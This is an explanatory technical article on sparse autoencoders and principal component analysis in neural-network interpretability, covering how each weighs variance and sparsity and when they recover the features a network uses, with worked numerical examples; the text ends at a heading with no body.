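# Sparse autoencoders and variance-dominated feature discovery: what sparsity assumes and when it recovers the features a network uses

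## Features, variance and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal signals of another neural network. It learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each signal from a few of them. Researchers hope that these directions correspond to things the other network represents, such as the language of a text. SAEs have been a popular tool since 2023 in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

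Older methods, of which principal component analysis (PCA) is the best known, look for the directions along which a network's activations vary most across inputs. But a network can depend on a feature it represents only weakly, and these methods rank such a feature near the bottom. An SAE instead looks for directions that are rarely active.

### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a vector of numbers called an activation. A language model takes text in short pieces called tokens, and each of its layers produces one activation per token. Activation space has one dimension for each number in the vector, so it has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M, a small open language model.

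A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space together with a strength, which varies from input to input and is zero when the property is absent. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write this assumption as a sum:

x ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ

Here x is the activation, dᵢ the direction of feature i and sᵢ its strength. The assumption has exceptions (language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions), but most work on SAEs starts from it.

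Neurons, the individual numbers in an activation, often don't align with features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents a thousand features there must let directions overlap, and reading off one feature then picks up a little of the others. A neuron that responds to several features does not prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions lie at 45 degrees to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the feature directions don't overlap.

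Overlap does little harm as long as the features are seldom present together. In the smallest example that Shi and colleagues work out, two features share one number. Each is present with strength 1 on a fraction p of inputs, independently of the other, and the network stores h = s₁ − s₂. A decoder that reads positive values of h as the first feature and negative values as the second is wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability p². It reproduces a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 0.95 when each feature is present on 5% of inputs and zero when each is present on half of them. The best linear decoder reproduces half of each feature's variance whatever p is. Whether the features can share a number this way therefore depends on their firing rate, the share of inputs on which a feature is active. A feature with a low firing rate is called sparse,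 and one with a high firing rate is called dense.

### Ranking directions by variance

The variance of a set of activations along a direction is their average squared distance from the mean, measured along that direction. PCA first finds the direction with the most variance, called the first principal component or PC1. Each later component is the direction with the most variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until there are as many components as dimensions. A dominant direction is one that carries most of the variance.

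PCA ranks directions by variance, which puts rare features at a disadvantage. If a feature is either absent or present at strength s, and nothing else varies along its direction, its variance there is s²p(1 − p), where p is the firing rate. At equal strength, a feature that is active on half of all inputs has about 25 times the variance of one that is active on 1% of them, so the rare feature would need about five times the strength to match it. This calculation does not take the network's output into account. PCA also returns perpendicular directions, at most one per dimension, so it cannot list all the features of a network in superposition. When two independent features have exactly equal variance, PCA cannot distinguish their directions from any rotated pair in the same plane.

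Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, raised a similar objection to using PCA on photographs. They argued that PCA suits data that form a Gaussian cloud, whereas natural scenes are full of edges, which correlations between pairs of pixels cannot describe. They assumed instead that any image needs only a few descriptors from a large set, and they minimised the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity spread over many descriptors. On artificial images, the method recovered the components used to make them, even where those components overlapped. On natural scenes, it learned localised, oriented patterns much like the receptive fields of simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied the case of more descriptors than input dimensions.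 Work on superposition in toy networks in 2022 gave researchers a reason to try sparse coding on language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published results in 2023 in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, as did Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic in a separate study that year.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation x̂:

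z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and all four are learned during training. Each entry of z is the strength of one latent on the input. A latent is a unit of the SAE, and its direction is a column of D. The columns of D form the dictionary, and the number of columns is the dictionary width. The function σ makes most entries of z zero. Many papers call latents "features", but a latent may not match a feature of the network, so the two need separate words.

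The dictionary is usually much wider than the activation. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons with widths from 512 to 131,072, and studied one with width 4,096 most closely. Recovering so many strengths from so few numbers is possible only if the strengths are sparse. Iterative methods solve this problem more exactly than a single encoder step. Bricken and colleagues avoided them partly because they might extract features that the network itself cannot access, whereas an SAE resembles one of the network's own layers. Shi and colleagues note that no one has yet tested this argument empirically.

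Training minimises, on average over many activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(z) is a penalty that grows as z becomes less sparse, and λ sets its weight. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that an autoencoder with a linear encoder and decoder, and fewer latents than dimensions, achieves no lower reconstruction error than PCA. An SAE therefore differs from PCA because of its extra latents, nonlinear encoder and sparsity constraint. Variance still affects the objective, because ignoring a direction adds the most squared error when the activations vary most along it.

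Suppose an activation lies exactly along one feature's direction, with strength 1. A dictionary that contains this direction reconstructs the activation with one latent of strength 1. A dictionary with two perpendicular directions in the same plane, each 45 degrees from the feature, also reconstructs it exactly, but needs two latents with strengths of about 0.71 each, a sum of 1.41. The reconstruction error is the same for both dictionaries, so only the sparsity term distinguishes them.

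The main variants differ in how they enforce sparsity. In the 2023 versions, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and S(z) is the L1 penalty, the sum of the strengths. The dictionary directions must then have a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, leaving the reconstruction unchanged. Even with fixed lengths, the L1 penalty grows with the strength of each active latent, so it pushes the strengths of correctly active latents below their proper values. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a related problem with a latent whose input is high when its feature is present and low, though not always negative, when the feature is absent. ReLU lets some of the low values through as false positives. Lowering the constant b removes them but makes every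 true strength too small.

The TopK variant drops the sparsity penalty. Its encoder keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied this variant to language models at OpenAI and trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Up to 90% of latents died, meaning they stopped activating during training, when no countermeasures were used, compared with 7% in the largest SAE with countermeasures.

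A fixed k assigns as many latents to an uninformative token as to a complicated one. BatchTopK, introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), instead keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs processed together in training. In the paper's experiments, some tokens activated a single latent while others activated more than 80. After training, a single threshold for all latents replaces this selection, so that the result for one input does not depend on the other inputs in the batch.

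Rajamanoharan and colleagues' JumpReLU variant gives every latent its own learned threshold θ. Values below θ become zero and values above it pass through unchanged, which removes the false alarms without shrinking the true strengths. The penalty counts active latents regardless of their strength. This count changes in jumps, so for any single input a slight change in θ normally has no effect on the loss, which leaves no slope for training to use. The average loss over many inputs does change smoothly, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate its slope from the inputs whose values fall in a narrow window around θ. The drawback is that λ again controls the number of active latents only indirectly.

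Researchers summarise a trained SAE with a few numbers, including L0, the average number of latents active on one input, and explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction reproduces. An explained variance of 0.9 means the squared error is a tenth of what one would get by always predicting the mean activation. Neither number shows that the dictionary matches the features the network uses. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct activations perfectly by having a latent for every direction in the space, without revealing any structure. The dictionary's width doesn't give the number of features either. The SAE that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 had 34 million latents, but only about 12 million ever activated, and some of those may be near-duplicates.

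The direct measure is recovery, which is how closely the learned directions match the true ones. Cosine similarity measures this match, with a value of 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. Researchers can measure recovery only if they know the true directions, which they almost never do outside artificial data. Good recovery depends on conditions described in the theory of dictionary learning.

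### Structure in the activations and what the network uses

Claims about features can concern which directions, at which strengths, make up an activation vector, or which of those directions the rest of the network reads. A feature is used if later computation reads it, so that changing it changes the output in the expected way. A property can be easy to decode from an activation even if nothing downstream depends on it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features accordingly. The weakest level requires that some decoder can extract the property from the activation, a higher level requires that interventions on the feature change the network's behaviour, and the highest requires that an account in terms of features correctly predicts the results of interventions not used to build it.

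An SAE is trained only on activations. Bricken and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the features' effects on the output can then serve as an independent check. They take no position on whether networks are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

The most common check is ablation, in which researchers set a latent's strength to zero by subtracting its contribution from the activation, run the rest of the network, and compare the outputs. Cunningham and colleagues did this with a latent that activates on apostrophes. The prediction for the token "s" fell most, as expected if the network used the latent's direction to continue words like "it's". Some researchers set the strength to its average instead, since zero can produce an activation that never occurs in normal operation. Steering instead raises the strength. Anthropic did this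 in 2024 with a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting chatbot worked the bridge into its answers.

Activation patching borrows the new value from another input. Cunningham and colleagues gave Pythia models sentences in which Alice gives a snack to Bob, then replaced the strengths of selected latents with those from the same sentence about Vanessa:

x′ = x + Σ (z̄ᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ

The sum runs over the selected latents. Here z̄ᵢ is a latent's strength in the Vanessa sentence and zᵢ is its strength in the original. If replacing the strengths of a few latents makes the model predict "Vanessa", those latents carry the information about the name that the model uses. This took fewer replacements with latents than with principal components.

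A cruder test replaces the whole activation with its reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts text. How good the result looks depends on the comparison. When Gao and colleagues substituted the output of their largest SAE into GPT-4, it scored 98.2% on a scale where 0% means setting the activation to zero. But the resulting model predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The SAE with the lower reconstruction error also doesn't always preserve the model's predictions better. On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels they tried, but preserved the model's predictions better only at the sparsest.

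Shi and colleagues describe a result from Gurnee and colleagues (2026) that separates variance from use more sharply. For each word in a model's vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues computed the direction in which a small change to the activation most affects the chance of producing that word, either immediately or later. They then split the activation vectors for whole concepts into a part built from 16 of these directions and a remainder. The first part typically held only 6 to 7% of the variance. In a task where the model had to name members of a category, swapping this part for that of a second concept brought the second concept into the model's top five answers on 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which held more than 90% of the variance, did so on 5%. The models are proprietary and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, so the exact percentages are tentative. The direction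 of the gap matters more, because PCA would rank the remainder first even though swapping it had less effect on the answers.

Gurnee's group found the influential part by starting from the output. SAE training instead rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, so later layers will read those latents only by chance or if sparse features tend to be the ones the network uses. That tendency is plausible, because a network gains from packing many features into one layer only if they are sparse, and it has little reason to pack in features it never reads. But a network may also use a dense feature, and a sparse pattern in the activations may have no effect on anything. When does selecting for sparsity instead of variance find the features a network uses?

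## A classifier whose second feature carries 5% of the variance

Variance and use can come apart even in a network small enough to check completely. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute features that they had chosen in advance, so they knew what each finished network had to represent. In the simplest case, every input was a list of several dozen zeros and ones, and the network had to report two things about it:

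easy feature = A

hard feature = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

A, W, X, Y and Z are separate entries of the list, and the remaining entries are random. The easy feature is the value of A. The hard feature is 1 when an odd number of W, X, Y and Z are 1. It is hard because knowing any three of those four entries doesn't help predict it. Each feature equals 1 on half of the inputs, and the two are independent.

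The network was a multilayer perceptron, in which each unit applies a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. Its last hidden layer, called the penultimate layer, had 64 units. Each of the two answers depends on one weighted sum of those 64 values, so the two features play the same role from that layer onwards. After training, the network gave both answers correctly on all the test inputs.

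To measure how strongly the layer represents a feature, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the activations from the feature's value by linear regression and recorded the share of variance that the prediction explains. For a feature that is 1 on half of the inputs, this amounts to comparing two averages. If μ₁ is the mean activation when the feature is 1 and μ₀ the mean when it is 0, the feature accounts for a variance of

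‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / 4

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases*, a later paper on what the experiment means for neuroscience, that the easy feature carries over 50% of the variance and the hard feature about 5%. Variance is proportional to the square of distance, so a tenfold difference in variance means that the two averages are only about three times as far apart for the easy feature as for the hard one.

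These networks use both features. In one of them, Lampinen and colleagues could flip the network's answer for either feature on every test input by adding multiples of that feature's μ₁ − μ₀ to the activations or subtracting them. The other answer stayed the same unless they pushed extremely far along the hard feature's direction. Flipping the hard answers took a smaller push, as expected, since the hard feature's averages are closer together.

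### What three common analyses report

In a plot of the first two principal components, the activations form two clusters, and the easy feature alone determines which cluster an input falls into. The hard feature appears only on the third component. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on more easy features, each addition pushed the hard feature one component further down, to the sixth when there were four easy features. They also tried keeping only the top few components of one network's activations. With two components, the network still computed the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. A researcher who looked at only the first two components would see no sign that the network also computes the hard feature.

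With regression, the result depends on the direction of the prediction. Neuroscientists often measure how much of the activity they record a model can explain. By that measure, a model of the classifier with only the easy feature explains over 50%, and adding the hard feature raises the score by about five points. Looking at single units gives the same impression, since most of the 64 respond to the easy feature, and even those that carry information about the hard one tend to vary more with the easy one. Predicting the feature from the activations removes the gap, because a weighted sum of the 64 activations is enough to get the hard answer right every time, as the network's own output shows. But a researcher can run that regression only after thinking of the feature to look for.

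Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two networks, or a network and a brain, whose units do not correspond. The researcher computes the distance between the activations for each pair of inputs in each system, then correlates the two lists of distances. Features with more variance contribute more to these distances. If the classifier's total variance is 100, then by the formula above the easy feature adds at least 200 to the squared distance between two inputs that differ in it, while the hard feature adds only about 20. A network trained on both features therefore looks very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Some networks trained on the same hard features even looked less similar to each other than to networks that computed easier features of the same inputs. The pattern held when Lampinen and colleagues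 used cosine distance, which ignores the length of the activation vectors, and when they correlated ranks instead of distances.

### Why the hard feature gets so little variance

Training order explains part of the gap. The easy feature has a large head start because a linear decoder can read it from the penultimate layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Its variance also kept growing long after the network had mastered it, particularly while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest. To test the effect of order, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone until they had mastered it, then added the easy one. The hard feature began with more variance, but the easy feature soon overtook it, and the final gap was only somewhat smaller. Training the easy feature first changed little, since networks learn it first anyway.

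Lampinen and colleagues found a similar effect of frequency. Between two features of equal difficulty, the one present on 10% of inputs explained less variance than the one present on 50%, although the network computed both perfectly. They suggest that a common feature produces more updates during training, so the network learns it earlier. That can't fully explain the difference, because even at equal strength the factor p(1 − p) gives the common feature nearly three times the variance of the rare one (0.25 versus 0.09).

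The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not equivalent. The two-input version of the hard feature, XOR, is 1 when exactly one of X and Y is 1. One network might have a unit for "X or Y" and a unit for "not both", and output 1 when both are on. Another might have units for "X only" and "Y only", and output 1 when either is on.

| X | Y | XOR | "X or Y", "not both" | "X only", "Y only" |
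|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The first network's activations are identical for the two middle rows, so they don't show which of the two entries was 1. The second network's activations are identical for the top and bottom rows. Each network loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. XOR explains only a third of the variance in either pair of units, even though both units serve only to compute it. The other two thirds comes from differences between inputs with the same answer. By contrast, a unit that copies an easy feature such as A varies only with A, so A explains all of its variance.

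Lampinen and colleagues therefore ran another regression for the hard feature, predicting the activations from the combination of its input values (16 possible combinations for the four-entry version) instead of from the answer. This regression also credits the hard feature with any intermediate step that depends only on those inputs. When the network had learned both features together, a large gap between them remained. When it had learned the hard feature first, the gap vanished, and in some cases the hard feature came out slightly ahead. The two causes together therefore account for most of the difference, but neither is enough alone.

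The generous regression may overstate the variance explained by the hard feature, because it includes any trace of the four entries, whether or not that trace helps compute the answer. Even in an untrained network, which computes nothing useful, the combinations explain more variance than the easy feature. The correction also requires knowing in advance which inputs matter, and Lampinen and colleagues doubt that anyone could apply it to a language model or a brain.

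Assuming that complicated features are always the weak ones would not correct for the bias either. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, usually represented simpler features more strongly in the layer before the output, but they also favoured features that they had to report earlier in a sequence. A plain convolutional image network favoured colour, the easiest feature to learn. A residual image network, in which each block's input also skips ahead and is added to its output, favoured shape, the feature it learned most slowly. When the images included irrelevant objects and each feature had only two possible answers, the residual network favoured colour and texture instead. Even in the small classifier, combining the common Adam training method with dropout, which switches off random units during training, could make the hard feature slightly stronger than the easy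 one. The statement in *Representation biases* that the biases generally persist under dropout therefore slightly oversimplifies the 2024 results.

### Complex features in an image classifier

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar pattern in ResNet50, a standard residual network trained on ImageNet photographs. They did not know the true features, so they used non-negative matrix factorisation to extract 10,000 directions from the penultimate layer, about five for every unit. Like an SAE, this method rebuilds activations from a learned dictionary, but it requires every number in the dictionary and every strength to be zero or positive. The reconstructions preserved more than 99% of the network's predictions.

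Fel and colleagues used a linear decoder to try to recover a feature's strength from the output of each successive block. They scored a feature as more complex the later in the network it became decodable. Simple features included sky, sea, lines and watermarks, while whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. Complex features also tended to emerge later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between complexity and time of emergence.

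Fel and colleagues then measured how much each feature matters. The class scores are weighted sums of the penultimate layer, so a feature contributes its strength on an image times a fixed weight, and its importance is the average size of that contribution. By the end of training, the complex features were mostly the less important ones, although this pattern was absent after the first pass through the data. Even so, performance dropped noticeably when they progressively removed the most complex features. They call these "support features", which matter little individually but a good deal together.

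The importance score is related to variance, though. It rises with a feature's strength, and Fel and colleagues note that a frequent feature scores higher than a rare one with the same weight. Complex features may therefore seem unimportant partly because they are weak or rare, which also gives them low variance. The removal experiment doesn't depend on this averaged score, so it is better evidence that the network uses complex features. The study covers one architecture and one extraction method, and Fel and colleagues say that other methods, including SAEs, might produce different features.

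### Is it a bias?

One could object that this is not a bias, because variance measures a real and important difference between the features. The easy feature occupies more of the layer. Changing the network's answer for the easy feature takes a larger push, which suggests that this feature may withstand disturbance better. The difference also affects later learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the layer's activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy feature if the features predicted the label reliably.

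Lampinen and colleagues accept most of this in *Representation biases*. They reply that the bias lies in the conclusions researchers draw. PCA and RSA lead researchers to say that a network trained on both features does roughly what a network trained on the easy one does, but half of the first network's answers show that this is false. Their reply seems right, and it does not depend on what we call the difference in variance. It narrows the claim, though, because variance is still informative about robustness and what later training will pick up. They also stress that the high-variance features an analysis finds are real and affect the output, so the analysis is incomplete but not worthless.

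### If not variance, then what?

Variance is a poor guide to which directions the classifier uses, but treating all directions alike would be worse, because it would let in all the directions that don't affect the outputs. Each output depends on the layer through one set of 64 weights, so any change to the activations that is perpendicular to both sets changes neither output. The outputs therefore depend on only two dimensions. If a researcher rescaled all 64 dimensions to equal variance, the two that matter would hold 2/64 of the total, about 3%, and their variance would not distinguish them from the other 62.

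The exact count applies only to a layer that feeds two outputs directly. A language model has one output per vocabulary token, usually far more outputs than activation dimensions, so the same argument sets no useful limit there. But the problem remains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require, and in which how accurately a property could be decoded did not necessarily track its importance to the model's behaviour.

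Intervening on a direction can show whether the network uses it, as it did for the easy and hard features. But researchers must first choose a direction to test, and Lampinen and colleagues point out that candidates usually come from PCA, regression or clustering. A strong intervention can also mask a weaker feature that contributes to the same behaviour, making the stronger feature look like the whole explanation. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a complete description of what the system does. This would work for the classifier, because the easy feature alone would leave one of its two answers unexplained, but we are much further from a complete description of a language model's behaviour.

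Homomorphic encryption is the extreme case of a system using information that is hard to see in its activations. Data under ordinary encryption must be decrypted before anyone can compute with it. A homomorphic scheme allows computation on the encrypted data, and each step produces an encrypted version of the result that the same step would have given on the original. A system built this way could use a feature at every step while its activations looked like scrambled numbers to anyone without the key. So no statistical property of activations, including variance and sparsity, is guaranteed to reveal what a system uses. Lampinen and colleagues add that such computation is too slow for many practical purposes, which may help explain why brains and trained networks end up with more readable formats. Every method for finding features in activations relies on the format being regular in some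 way.

### The warning about sparse autoencoders

Lampinen and colleagues (2024) extend the argument to SAEs in their closing discussion. Squared reconstruction error favours high-variance directions, so an SAE may neglect weaker features that the network needs. In the classifier, a dictionary without the easy feature would lose over half of the variance, while one without the hard feature would lose about 5%. The error therefore favours learning the easy feature first, but a wide enough dictionary with enough active latents can still represent both. The bias towards high-variance directions could be much stronger in some language models, where a single direction holds up to 99.9% of the variance, as Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

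Lampinen and colleagues did not test the warning. They trained no SAEs on their networks, and *Representation biases* does not discuss SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later found a similar bias in SAEs trained on artificial activations, which recovered mainly the most frequent features. That bias is towards frequent features, however, so it is not direct evidence about hard ones.

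The classifier would also be an odd test for an SAE because both of its features are dense. Each is present on half of the inputs, so a preference for rarely active directions wouldn't help an SAE distinguish the hard feature from variation that the outputs ignore. Lampinen and colleagues report that harder features have sparser representations, but they mean that decoding those features relies on fewer of the 64 units. Sparsity could help an SAE find a weak feature that variance would miss only if that feature were absent from most inputs.

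## Two features and one source of noise, worked by hand

A two-dimensional example shows how sparsity can pick out a weak feature that is absent from most inputs, and how some kinds of noise interfere. Suppose feature A points along (1, 0) with strength 10, and feature B points along (0.6, 0.8) with strength 2. The two directions are 53 degrees apart. Each feature is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, and nothing else affects the activation. When B is present, it adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6).

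### A rare, strong feature

By the formula s²p(1 − p), A has a variance of 4.75 and B a variance of 0.19, which is 25 times smaller. PCA needs only the variances of the two coordinates and their covariance, and the contributions of independent features add up:

variance of the first coordinate = 0.0475 × (10² + 1.2²) = 4.818

variance of the second coordinate = 0.0475 × 1.6² = 0.122

covariance = 0.0475 × 1.2 × 1.6 = 0.091

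The angle θ between PC1 and the first axis satisfies tan 2θ = 2 × 0.091 / (4.818 − 0.122), which gives θ ≈ 1.1 degrees. PC1 lies almost exactly along A and accounts for 97.6% of the variance. PC2 must be perpendicular to PC1, which puts it 38 degrees away from B. PC2 also gives almost no information about B's direction, because whatever direction B had, at this strength and firing rate, PC1 would stay within 1.2 degrees of A and PC2 within 1.2 degrees of the perpendicular to A.

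We compare a dictionary of the true directions with a dictionary of the two principal components. We set the decoder's constants so that an input with neither feature has strengths of zero.

| Features present | Share of inputs | Activation | Strengths on A, B | Strengths on PC1, PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A only | 4.75% | (10, 0) | 10, 0 | 10.00, −0.19 |
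| B only | 4.75% | (1.2, 1.6) | 0, 2 | 1.23, 1.58 |
| Both | 0.25% | (11.2, 1.6) | 10, 2 | 11.23, 1.38 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so reconstruction error does not distinguish them. The true dictionary uses an average of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 latents per input. The principal components use two latents whenever either feature is present, for an average of 2 × 0.0975 = 0.195. (An SAE's strengths cannot be negative, so it would need another latent for the −0.19, but the number active at once would be the same.) The L1 penalty also favors the true dictionary, but by a smaller margin, with an average sum of strengths of 0.60 compared with 0.65 for the principal components.

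The number of active latents doesn't depend on B's variance. If B had strength 0.02 instead of 2, the true dictionary would still use 0.10 latents per input. Strength does matter once the SAE is allowed to leave errors. Suppose training adds a penalty λ for every active latent. On an input with only B present, using B's latent adds λ to the loss and leaving it off adds a squared error of 4, so B is worth representing only if λ is below 4. For A the limit is 100. These limits depend on how strong a feature is when present but not on how often it fires, whereas PCA ranks directions by variance, which a low firing rate also reduces.

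The result also depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity. A TopK SAE with k = 2 allows two active latents on every input, so in two dimensions its sparsity limit doesn't constrain the directions. With k = 1, the true dictionary makes an error only when both features are present, and its average squared error is 0.006, compared with 0.079 for the principal components.

However, sparsity does not single out the true features if the dictionary has spare latents. A third latent pointing along (11.2, 1.6), active only on inputs with both features, would lower the average number of active latents from 0.10 to 0.0975 and would also lower the sum of strengths. The gain is tiny here because A and B rarely occur together, but it would grow if they did so often.

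### Noise on every input along one direction

We now replace feature A with Gaussian noise along the same direction, (1, 0), with a standard deviation of 10. The noise is present on every input, unlike A, and accounts for 99.8% of the variance. The activation is (n + 1.2, 1.6) when B is present and (n, 0) when B is absent, where n is the noise on that input.

A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs this exactly. But so does a dictionary in which B's direction has moved by any multiple t of (1, 0), because the noise latent can make up the difference:

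n(1, 0) + 2(0.6, 0.8) = (n − 2t)(1, 0) + 2(0.6 + t, 0.8)

Both sides use two latents. On inputs without B, one latent is enough. L0 is therefore 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 for every t, so it does not determine B's direction. (With non-negative strengths, the noise needs one latent for each sign, but only one of them is active at a time.) Doing the same with the rare feature A would have activated an extra latent on nearly every input with B. Here the latent along (1, 0) is already active, so using it to absorb part of B does not increase L0.

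An L1 penalty favors the wrong direction for B's latent. The noise alone has an average absolute value of 7.98. With the true direction, an input with B adds 2 to the L1 penalty. With (0, 1) instead, B's latent needs a strength of only 1.6, but the noise latent has to represent n + 1.2 instead of n. This raises the noise latent's average absolute value by only 0.06, because the extra 1.2 lengthens a positive n about as often as it shortens a negative one. The total added penalty is about 1.66, compared with 2 for the true direction. The exact minimum is at a direction about 5 degrees from (0, 1) and 32 degrees from B.

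The L1 penalty is more useful for the noise direction. Two latents at equal angles on either side of (1, 0) could also reproduce the noise exactly, and the objective of a TopK SAE with enough active latents doesn't penalize this. But the summed strength that L1 penalizes is smallest only when the active latent points exactly along the activation, as Delisle and Tan prove for the general case. So in this example L1 finds the correct direction for the noise but not for B.

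Projecting out the noise direction before training doesn't help either. PC1 is within 0.06 degrees of (1, 0), so one could remove it without knowing anything about the noise, as Delisle and Tan do with the dominant direction of several language models. But this leaves only (0, 1.6) of B, and an SAE trained on that learns (0, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with B's true direction.

How much this matters depends on whether the direction is used to detect B or to reconstruct it. The second coordinate is 1.6 when B is present and 0 otherwise, so an encoder that reads only that coordinate detects B without error. Reading along B's own direction would be much worse, because 0.6 of the noise falls on it, giving a standard deviation of 6 against a signal of 2. The encoder should therefore read along (0, 1), while the decoder should write along (0.6, 0.8). An SAE that learns (0, 1) for both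 recovers B's strength up to a constant factor, but its decoder direction is wrong. Ablating its latent would leave B's component along (1, 0) in place, and a later layer could still read it.

The data do contain the missing information. The second coordinate shows which inputs have B, so a researcher can subtract the average activation without B from the average with it and get (1.2, 1.6). The noise is independent of B, so it averages out, but only over many examples. With about 7,000 examples of B, or 140,000 inputs in all, the estimate of B's direction has a standard error of about 3 degrees. Neither L0 nor L1 uses this information, because both penalties are computed on one input at a time and don't depend on whether the noise latent's strength is correlated with B's.

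### Noise spread over a thousand directions

In the last case, the activation has 1,000 dimensions, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 in each. The total variance of the noise is 1,000 × 0.09 = 90, which is 474 times B's variance. Even when B is present, it contributes only 4 to the activation's squared length, which averages about 94.

Yet B is easy to detect. The activation's component along B's direction is 2 plus noise when B is present and only noise when it is absent. This noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, and noise in the other 999 directions doesn't affect this component. A threshold of 1 is 3.3 standard deviations from both 0 and 2, so it misses B on about one in 2,300 inputs where B is present and fires by mistake on about one in 2,300 where B is absent. In the previous case, where the noise along B's direction had a standard deviation of 6, the same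 threshold would fire on 57% of inputs with B and 43% of those without it. The total noise variance is similar in the two cases (90 here and 100 there), but here almost all of it is in directions other than B's.

The SAE's training objective favors learning B here. Each time B's latent fires on an input with B, it removes about 4.1 from the squared error. A latent along a noise-only direction, firing on the 5% of inputs with the largest values in that direction, removes about 0.4 each time. Still, a dictionary that represented B perfectly and ignored the noise would explain only about 0.2% of the variance.

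PCA would succeed in this case, given enough inputs. The variance along B's direction is 0.09 + 0.19 = 0.28, compared with 0.09 in every other direction, so PC1 is B, although it holds only 0.3% of the variance. PCA would fail if there were a second feature, C, with the same strength and firing rate as B and a direction 53 degrees from B's. PC1 would then fall halfway between them, 27 degrees from each.

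### What variances and covariances leave out

PCA fails in these cases because it uses only second-order statistics, meaning the variances of the coordinates and the covariances between pairs of them. If the strengths of features A and B had been Gaussian, with the same variances as before and no noise, the activations would form a Gaussian cloud. Independent Gaussian strengths along PC1 and PC2, with suitable variances, would produce exactly the same cloud, so no amount of data and no method of analysis could show that the feature directions were A and B rather than the principal components.

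Rescaling a Gaussian cloud to have variance 1 in every direction makes its directions indistinguishable. *σ-PCA* (2023), a paper on learning linear transformations, compares such a Gaussian to a circle, which looks the same after any rotation. Variance can identify the axes of an elongated cloud, but these need not be the directions that generated it.

Because each feature is either present or absent, the activations in the first case fall on four points instead of forming a Gaussian cloud. The lines from the "neither" point to the "A only" and "B only" points run exactly along A and B. PCA cannot use this structure because it depends only on the covariance matrix, which is the same as for the Gaussian version.

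The loss can be large for photographs. Olshausen and Field computed principal components of small patches of natural scenes, and found that images with the same amplitude at every spatial frequency but randomised phases gave components that looked identical. Randomising the phases destroys edges and objects, so PCA had not picked up on them. In a companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), they started from an image of squiggly lines and generated new images to match its statistics. Matching the joint statistics of 3 × 3 blocks of pixels reproduced the lines, but matching those of pairs of pixels up to eight pixels apart did not, even though the pairs covered a much larger neighbourhood.

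### Rare firing as a departure from the Gaussian

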